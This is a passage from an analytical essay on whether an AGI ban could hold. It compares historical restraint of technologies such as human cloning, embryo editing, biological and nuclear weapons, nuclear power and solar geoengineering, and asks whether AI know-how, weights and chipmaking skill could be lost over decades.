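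The norm therefore survived a violation. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and nobody is known to have repeated it. The three births also did little to help anyone who wanted to copy the experiment, because CRISPR was already widely available and safety remained unproven. An edited embryo can be a mosaic of cells with different DNA, and doctors can test only a few of those cells without destroying the embryo.

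Demand has been low too, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to parents who would pass the disorder to every embryo. The larger market would be for enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry told an audience of investors, scientists and parents that heritable editing was only for enhancement, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted things like smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing would work well for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing.

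This restraint now faces its first real commercial pressure. By 2025, three American start-ups were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Two have since closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a founder of one of them, then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that the new company was testing its technology in cells in September 2026. The third company, Preventive, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

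In the United States, the main legal barrier to heritable embryo editing is a clause that stops the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos, which Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call for a moratorium of at least ten years. Even people who want restraint often ask only for a delay. In 2021, an international society of stem cell researchers moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

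### Biological weapons

Governments had a military reason to want biological weapons, and several had programmes. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons. Sharpe attributes this restraint to moral horror and fear that the weapons would spread, but adds that the choice was relatively easy because nobody could profit from them and the great powers had more effective weapons.

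The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

This is the most worrying precedent for an agreement on AGI. A superpower broke a treaty from the beginning and continued its programme for nearly two decades, while other governments suspected it but could not prove it. Korzekwa calls it the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. The same amount of time would almost certainly be enough for a secret project to develop AGI.

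The convention is an imperfect precedent for the AI treaty proposals because they include inspections and it did not. A large data centre is also hard to hide, whereas a laboratory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. A small team working on algorithms, however, is easier to hide.

The convention probably did some good anyway. No country now admits to having biological weapons, so a government that wants them has to work in secret and can't recruit openly or publish its research. But a ban that partly works is much more useful against a weapon that has to be made and used many times than against a technology that only has to be invented once.

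### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that states wanted very badly. Maas reports that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered ended without a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A University of Michigan essay calls it impressive that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has kept an 80-year-old technology to so few countries.

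Nuclear restraint is impressive because many more countries could have built the bomb than did. Some relied on an ally's weapons instead, and others gave in to pressure or decided that a bomb would make them less safe. The materials are also hard to produce, and inspectors can watch the plants that make them.

But all of this came after the invention. The equivalent of preventing AGI would have been an agreement in the early 1940s that nobody would build the first bomb. AI Impacts lists a delay in nuclear research early in the Second World War among the cases it has not investigated, but the first bomb still exploded in 1945.

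The success rate for nuclear weapons would also be too low to prevent AGI. Nine countries have the weapons, about a quarter of those that had programmes, so about three-quarters refrained or gave up. If each of the ten or so companies near the AI frontier had an independent 75% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrained would be about 6%. The companies' decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows how restraint could greatly limit a technology's spread and still fail to prevent its development.

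Countries have also agreed to limit how they test and deploy nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing them in the atmosphere under a 1963 treaty, after a public outcry over fallout. Sharpe points out that they moved the tests underground, so the treaty redirected nuclear development more than it slowed it.

### Nuclear power

Public opposition and safety rules held back nuclear power without a worldwide ban. In the early years, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction, much as has happened with solar panels. Around 1970, opposition and regulation began to raise the cost. Korzekwa writes that safety oversight eventually made American plants ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so high costs and low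 demand reinforced each other.

Some countries went further. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, but France kept building them. AI Impacts puts the losses from this uneven halt at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, although Korzekwa mentions tens of billions of dollars in some cases.

Nuclear regulators had little reason to loosen the rules, because people blame them for accidents but give them little credit for the electricity or clean air that a plant provides. Korzekwa thinks the same asymmetry helps explain why ethics boards approved so few challenge trials. Opponents of nuclear power could also cite accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima for decades, even when they drew broader lessons than the accidents justified.

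A similar combination of cost and regulation might slow AGI. If every new model needed expensive safety tests, and officials took the blame for any disaster, developers might release fewer models and earn less from them. But power companies had coal and gas to fall back on, and they could learn to build reactors only by building them. An AI company can learn a great deal from models it never releases, and Korzekwa was very uncertain how much limits on deployment would hold back dangerous AI.

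### Solar geoengineering

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford. Scientists proposed it in 1974, but nobody has done it on a large scale.

Most of the restraint on solar geoengineering has come from scientists and environmental groups rather than laws. For about thirty years, climate scientists treated the subject as close to taboo. Then in 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Small campaign groups have still stopped outdoor experiments. They argue in part that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but its safety is hard to show without experiments.

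Geoengineering with sunlight-reflecting particles resembles AGI in that a single country could do it for the whole world. But that country would pay for it while everyone shared the benefits, and it would gain little by acting first. The particles work within months or years, so governments can also wait until warming does more damage, whereas a company that waits to build AGI may lose its market.

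The taboo's rapid collapse is also a warning. In a small research community, a few respected people can keep a subject off limits, but one of them can also end the taboo. AI research is now far too large for that kind of control, as Korzekwa already suspected in 2023.

### How the cases compare with AGI

The entries in the table are rough judgements, and those for AGI describe late 2026.

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Able actors | Visibility of the work | Would one violation undo the restraint? | Cheaper substitute |
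|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | Very low | Several laboratories | Low before a birth | No | Stem cells from skin, for medicine |
| Heritable editing | Low for disease, perhaps high for enhancement | Low | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | No, as 2018 showed | Embryo screening |
| Biological weapons | None | Moderate | Dozens of states | Very low | No, though one attack could be disastrous | Other weapons |
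| Spread of nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Dozens of states | Fairly high | No | An ally's protection, for some |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Some | Dozens of states | Very high | No | Coal and gas |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for whoever pays | Low | Dozens of states | High once it begins | Yes | None as cheap |
| AGI | Enormous | Potentially very high | About ten companies, probably more later | High for large data centres, low for research | Probably | Less general AI, in part |

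AGI offers a very high reward to whoever builds it, and restraint would have to be complete. Korzekwa explains that the harm from most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a rule that worked as well as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

None of the successful cases fully shares this combination. Solar geoengineering comes closest, since one actor could end the restraint and the total benefit is enormous, but no actor could keep most of that benefit. The atomic bomb before 1945 had both features, and nobody managed to prevent it. Biological weapons fall in between, since they offered a smaller military reward that was still enough for a superpower to cheat.

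Maas identifies other differences that make AI harder to restrain. People have found it easier to give up projects that required many steps, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. A company developing AGI can sell each model it makes. Restraint was also easier when one institution controlled the whole project, as with many military programmes, or when the public felt a strong aversion to the project. Sharpe adds that several of the best-known agreements were made between 1963 and 1975, when relations between the great powers may have been unusually favourable.

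Two differences between AGI and nuclear weapons favour AGI's opponents. Many countries could have built the bomb by the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the companies that could build AGI soon are all in the United States or China. Every country that sought the bomb after 1945 also knew that it worked, whereas nobody has a finished AGI to copy, at least under a strict definition. Both advantages would shrink as methods spread and costs fell.

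### The cases that people forget

Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because people notice the weapons that exist and overlook the ones that nobody built. A secret project that officials rejected may leave no public record, and a technology that never became widespread may not seem to have been an option. Historians know about Teller's giant bomb because Teller was famous and left plans, but they cannot count the proposals that cautious officials turned down in meetings.

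Even when records survive, people can misread them. Maas complains that when a government gives up a powerful technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume the technology would never have worked. This happens, but the opposite mistake is just as easy, because a government that abandons a failing project may prefer to say it was being responsible. Maas lists Project Excalibur, a planned missile defence in space, among the technologies the United States gave up because of risks and treaties. But AI Impacts puts it in a separate list of technologies that people may have failed to pursue for other reasons.

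Restraint is probably more common than people think, but nobody knows by how much. Forgotten cases of restraint would help AGI's opponents only if the technologies involved resembled AGI. Hundreds of abandoned weapons with obvious substitutes would be weak evidence that people would forgo a technology that could transform the whole economy.

### The cases that are only late

The opposite problem is that someone may still build a technology that now seems restrained. John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733, but a historian writing in 1730 could have described it as something weavers had never pursued. Human cloning and heritable editing may seem permanently rejected in 2026 but only delayed by 2100. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975. If they had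 not met until 2075, the pause would now look like a major example of restraint.

Cloning also shows how easy it is to overstate how long restraint has lasted. People have talked about cloned humans since 1997, but scientists could not make cloned human embryos until 2013, so the relevant period is about 13 years, not 29. The obstacles are still falling. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* describes replacing the cells that form the placenta in a cloned rhesus embryo, which developed into a monkey that was still alive at 17 months.

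Kelly takes this reasoning too far when he concludes that every ban is a postponement. His chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that had ended, so it could not have included a permanent one. This also distorts his finding that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. A ban that began in 1400 could last 500 years and still appear on the chart, while one that began in 1950 could appear only if it had ended within a few decades. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if the actual length of bans had not changed.

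### Why decades say little about centuries

Kelly did find a few long bans. Ming China kept its exploration ships at home for three centuries, and Italy restricted silk reeling for two. But he points out that technology took centuries to change in those days, and that foreigners eventually brought or developed what these societies had given up. Most modern cases are less than about sixty years old.

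To see how little sixty years can tell us, suppose that a restraint has held for *T* years and has a constant yearly rate of failure, *h*, that nobody knows. The chance of surviving *T* years is exp(−*hT*), so each year without a failure makes high values of *h* less plausible. If every value of *h* seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that the restraint lasts another *t* years is

∫exp(−*h*(*T* + *t*)) d*h* ÷ ∫exp(−*hT*) d*h* = *T*/(*T* + *t*),

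where both integrals run over all values of *h* above zero. A restraint that has lasted 50 years then has a 50% chance of lasting another 50, but only about a 9% chance of lasting another 500. For human cloning, 13 years of restraint would give about a 12% chance of another 100.

These numbers depend on the starting assumption, which allows for very high failure rates and gives no special weight to a ban that never fails. Someone who already thought a permanent ban was quite likely would get higher numbers, but mostly because of that assumption, because a restraint with a 1% chance of failing each year would still survive its first 50 years about 60% of the time.

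Combining cases from several technologies adds less evidence about restraint than it seems to. Six technologies, each restrained for 50 years, provide 300 years of experience, but all of it comes from the same half-century. The great powers fought no wars with each other in that period, and the same few governments backed most of the treaties. A major war or the collapse of international cooperation could end several restraints at once, and we have hardly any evidence about how well they would survive either.

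The ninth premise is therefore partly right. History gives good reason to think people can hold back some technologies for decades, including a few with great military or economic value. But there is no clear case of everyone holding back for that long from a technology that would have greatly rewarded whoever built it first.

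## Whether AI know-how could be lost

The tenth premise of the argument for inevitability is that the know-how to build advanced AI would survive a long halt. If people gradually forgot how to build it, a long ban would be easier to keep. The hazard rate would fall even if nobody's intentions changed, because anyone who broke the ban would first have to relearn the work.

People have lost technologies in several ways. A small population may have too few experts for others to learn from. A craft that passes from master to apprentice can die out within a generation if nobody takes it up. Secrecy limits how many people know a method, so it can be lost if a few people die. Suppliers may stop making an essential material, and a government can restrict a technology until hardly anyone practises it.

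### Skill loss in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over about 8,000 years, the Tasmanians probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. Wood and hide rot, so the evidence for some of these losses is indirect.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a mathematical model of how know-how could be lost. Each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or inventiveness, and the next generation copies the best of them. Somebody in a large group will probably surpass the old master, but in a small group perhaps nobody will, and the skill then declines a little each time.

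Suppose that the most common result falls short of the master's skill by α, and that β measures how widely results vary. With *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

Maintaining a skill takes about 80 learners if α is five times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β, as it might be for a harder skill. A group can therefore improve at simple skills while losing difficult ones. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* adds that small, isolated societies invent less, which makes it harder for them to replace what they lose.

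Critics dispute both the model and the example. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' simple tools suited the way they got their food, and that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that there is little evidence that people copy only the best performer, and little archaeological evidence that larger populations had more complex technology. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation alone destroys skills.

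The model is still useful for thinking about AI, because few people have trained a frontier AI system. But it assumes that people learn by imitating one another. Written instructions reduce copying errors, and computer files can be copied exactly.

### Greek fire and Japanese firearms

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies from the seventh century. The emperors kept the recipe secret, and they probably divided the knowledge so that few people understood the whole weapon. The secrecy worked well against enemies. In the early ninth century the Bulgars captured 36 spraying devices and a supply of the liquid, but there is no sign that they ever used them. But the secrecy also made the recipe easy to lose. The Byzantines seem to have stopped using Greek fire by 1204, perhaps partly because they could no longer get the right oil, and nobody today knows exactly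 how they made it.

AI companies could lose their unpublished methods in the same way if they closed and destroyed their files. But the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders, so the world would lose only months of progress. Although Greek fire was lost, armies in the twentieth century gained much the same capability by developing flamethrowers and napalm, as Bostrom's conjecture would predict.

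Japan is the standard example of a country suppressing a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted who could make guns. In a popular 1979 book, *Giving Up the Gun*, Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese had largely gone back to the sword.

Later historians found many more guns than this story suggests. David Howell, for example, has described how farmers kept them to drive animals away from their crops. The shoguns' armies had little use for guns anyway, because the long civil wars had ended. Gunsmiths went on making old-fashioned matchlocks until the nineteenth century, and when Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan still had people who could work on firearms. The policy kept the technology from advancing much but did not make people forget it. A cap on AI training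 could easily have the same effect, since engineers would keep practising on smaller models.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

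The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to fix the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute material
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited

Some accounts add the $23 million a second time and arrive at $92 million.

Engineers eventually traced the trouble to an impurity. The old process had left some of it in the material, and a later step depended on it, but nobody had known this. The new process removed more of the impurity, so the Fogbank it produced was worse.

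The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said the difficulties were normal for a new plant, though retirements had made them worse. GAO's findings partly support this. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's commentary, concludes that restoring production only needed some emphasis.

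The lost knowledge therefore probably cost less than $69 million. The impurity still shows how a complete recipe can fail, because the original workers could not have passed on what they did not know. But the agency was making good Fogbank again by spring 2008, roughly two years after the new plant opened, so a loss like this would delay a determined government but not stop it.

### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

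Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully record, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it. In a slightly revised version in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be long enough to make this necessary.

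Their first evidence is that the original designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years, the Los Alamos laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the difficulties were practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the best computer programs left out important physics, so they had to judge which results to trust. A newcomer with the right scientific background needed five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One designer had tried to put all this judgement into a classified textbook and given up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers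 in the late 1980s.

A pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 showed how judgement can fade. As some senior people left, their younger colleagues came to trust the computer programs more. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

The third body of evidence comes from countries that built the bomb later. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and spy, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy the bomb but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. Britain still needed over 1,000 non-industrial staff for the weapons work, and its engineers filled gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape. This table uses MacKenzie's dates, some of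 which are approximate.

| Country | Years from start to first atomic test | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 8 |
| China | 9 | 3 |

All four later countries took longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, but three of them then took less time than the Americans had to move from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for that step.

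They admit that the evidence has weaknesses. Designers who wanted to keep testing had a reason to say that written knowledge was not enough. The later countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, usually with fewer resources, so the table cannot show how long the design work alone took. But Iraq's experience suggests that buying equipment does not remove the need for skill. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs from abroad, yet it still had no bomb in 1991, after more than fifteen years of trying. A shortage of skilled people was one reason, and an Israeli air raid on its reactor was another.

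The main objection to uninvention is that a second attempt starts with the knowledge that success is possible. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that this knowledge and a wide understanding of the basics would make rebuilding the bomb "vastly easier". MacKenzie and Spinardi accept part of this argument. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to turn a modest research project into an enormous one, and Britain's test in 1952 encouraged France. Later countries could also skip approaches that the Americans had tried in parallel.

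"Vastly" seems too strong, because the later atomic programmes had this advantage and still took years. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* cites experts who doubted that people who had never built or tested warheads could quickly and reliably rebuild today's designs. A cruder bomb would be easier to build, though, and would be enough for many purposes.

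If a ban began before anyone built AGI, knowing what earlier developers had achieved would help later ones only to reach the AI capabilities of 2026.

### Papers, code and weights

The basic methods of AI are much easier to preserve than the skills of a weapons plant. Libraries, companies and individuals all over the world have copies of the important papers. The paper that introduced the Transformer is about fifteen pages long, and a good programmer can write a small working Transformer in a few hundred lines of code. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a large collection of public code in an Arctic mine, on film that it hopes will last 1,000 years.

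A bomb has thousands of parts that workers have to shape and join, and no two copies are quite the same. Once a program runs correctly, however, it does the same calculation for a novice as for its author. Old code may not run on new machines, but programmers can translate it or make a new computer imitate an old one.

A model with a trillion weights, or trained parameters, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, which fits on an ordinary disk. Disks fail after some years, so somebody has to keep making copies. If there are 100 copies of a model, and each has an independent 90% chance of disappearing within fifty years, the chance that all of them disappear is about 1 in 38,000. An order to delete the model would make the losses less independent, but it would fail if even one person kept a copy.

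People have downloaded open-weight models in huge numbers. Governments would have a much better chance of destroying models that companies have never released than open-weight ones, because far fewer copies exist.

### The skill of training large models

Training a frontier model takes practical skill that papers only partly describe. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures interrupted training of its largest Llama 3 model, which used about 16,000 chips, 419 times in 54 days. Engineers have to keep such a system working, notice when training is going wrong, and decide whether to change the data or the settings. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that this skill does not transfer easily to unfamiliar hardware.

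After ten years without large training runs, many of the engineers would still be working, though out of practice. After fifty, nearly all would have retired or died. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason why relearning a tacit skill should be easier than learning it the first time. But the first time did not take long, since OpenAI went from releasing GPT-2 in 2019 to training GPT-4 in 2022. If suitable chips still existed, a new generation could probably relearn most of the skill within about five years.

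They might not have to start from nothing, either. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that people learn skills useful for weapons by working at nuclear power stations. People working at ordinary data centres would similarly learn to run thousands of machines together. The small training runs that the MIRI draft treaty allows would also help people maintain some of their skills, though not those that matter only at large scale.

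### Chip fabrication

Chipmaking know-how looks the most fragile. It depends on thousands of specialised suppliers and on workers who have spent years adjusting particular machines. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had this trouble even though it already knew how to make those chips and had working factories to copy. A country trying to restart chipmaking fifty years after the last factory closed would have neither advantage.

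ASML took 18 years to get from a working EUV prototype to the first commercial chips. If relearning takes about as long as learning did, rebuilding the industry could take two decades or more. It might take longer if the suppliers of mirrors, lasers and chemicals were also gone. Builders could instead use larger numbers of older kinds of chip, which are easier to make.

A ban on AGI would not by itself cause this loss, because phones, cars and ordinary computers also need advanced chips. The skills will survive as long as factories make those chips. They would fade only if governments gave up much more than AI, or if a catastrophe such as a war over Taiwan destroyed the industry and nobody rebuilt it.

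The table gives rough judgements of what would be left if people stopped practising each skill but civilisation and ordinary computing otherwise continued. The last row assumes that every advanced chip factory closes.

| Ingredient | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Intact | Intact | Almost certainly intact |
| Public code | Mostly usable | Readable, but needs adapting | Partly readable, and programmers could rewrite the rest |
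| Downloaded weights | Many copies | Very probably some copies | Probably some copies, if anyone still cared to keep them |
| Skill of large training runs | Rusty | Mostly gone, perhaps five years to relearn | Gone, perhaps five years to relearn |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Badly damaged, years to restore | Mostly gone, perhaps two decades to rebuild | Gone, two decades or more to rebuild |

### Whether AI systems could keep the skills alive

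MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into machines. That barrier is much lower now because models have learned a good deal of practical judgement from examples and from trial and error, including how to choose AI experiments. A stored model keeps this judgement without the losses that occur when human experts forget, retire or die. All the apprentices in Henrich's account could learn from such a model at once.

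A copy of a strong 2026 model could therefore help novices write training code, diagnose failures and choose experiments. Nobody has tested whether people with no experience could use one to rebuild a frontier laboratory, but the model would probably shorten the five years considerably if they had computers to run it on.

An AI model would be less useful for rebuilding a chip factory. Companies such as TSMC and ASML keep many of their methods secret, and some of what their workers know may never have been written down where a model could learn it. A model could suggest experiments, but people or robots would still have to build the machines, run the experiments and wait for the results. A process might also depend on something nobody had noticed, as the process for making Fogbank did.

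Governments that wanted AI know-how to fade would therefore have to do more than stop frontier training. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling a system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons are for. A government usually controls its country's nuclear weapons system, but people in most countries already use AI in ordinary work. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, which would preserve the models and the skill of running them.

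Partial forgetting could still help enforce a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, and suggest that spies and inspectors might notice an attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons before it succeeded. If inspectors had a 20% chance each year of finding a secret AI project, they would catch about 36% of projects that took two years and 89% of those that took ten. Losing the skill of training large models might add a few years to a project, while losing advanced chipmaking could add decades.

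The tenth premise is therefore close to certain for the published methods and very likely for some of the weights. It is less certain for the chip industry, but that industry would probably disappear only in a world that had given up or lost far more than AGI.
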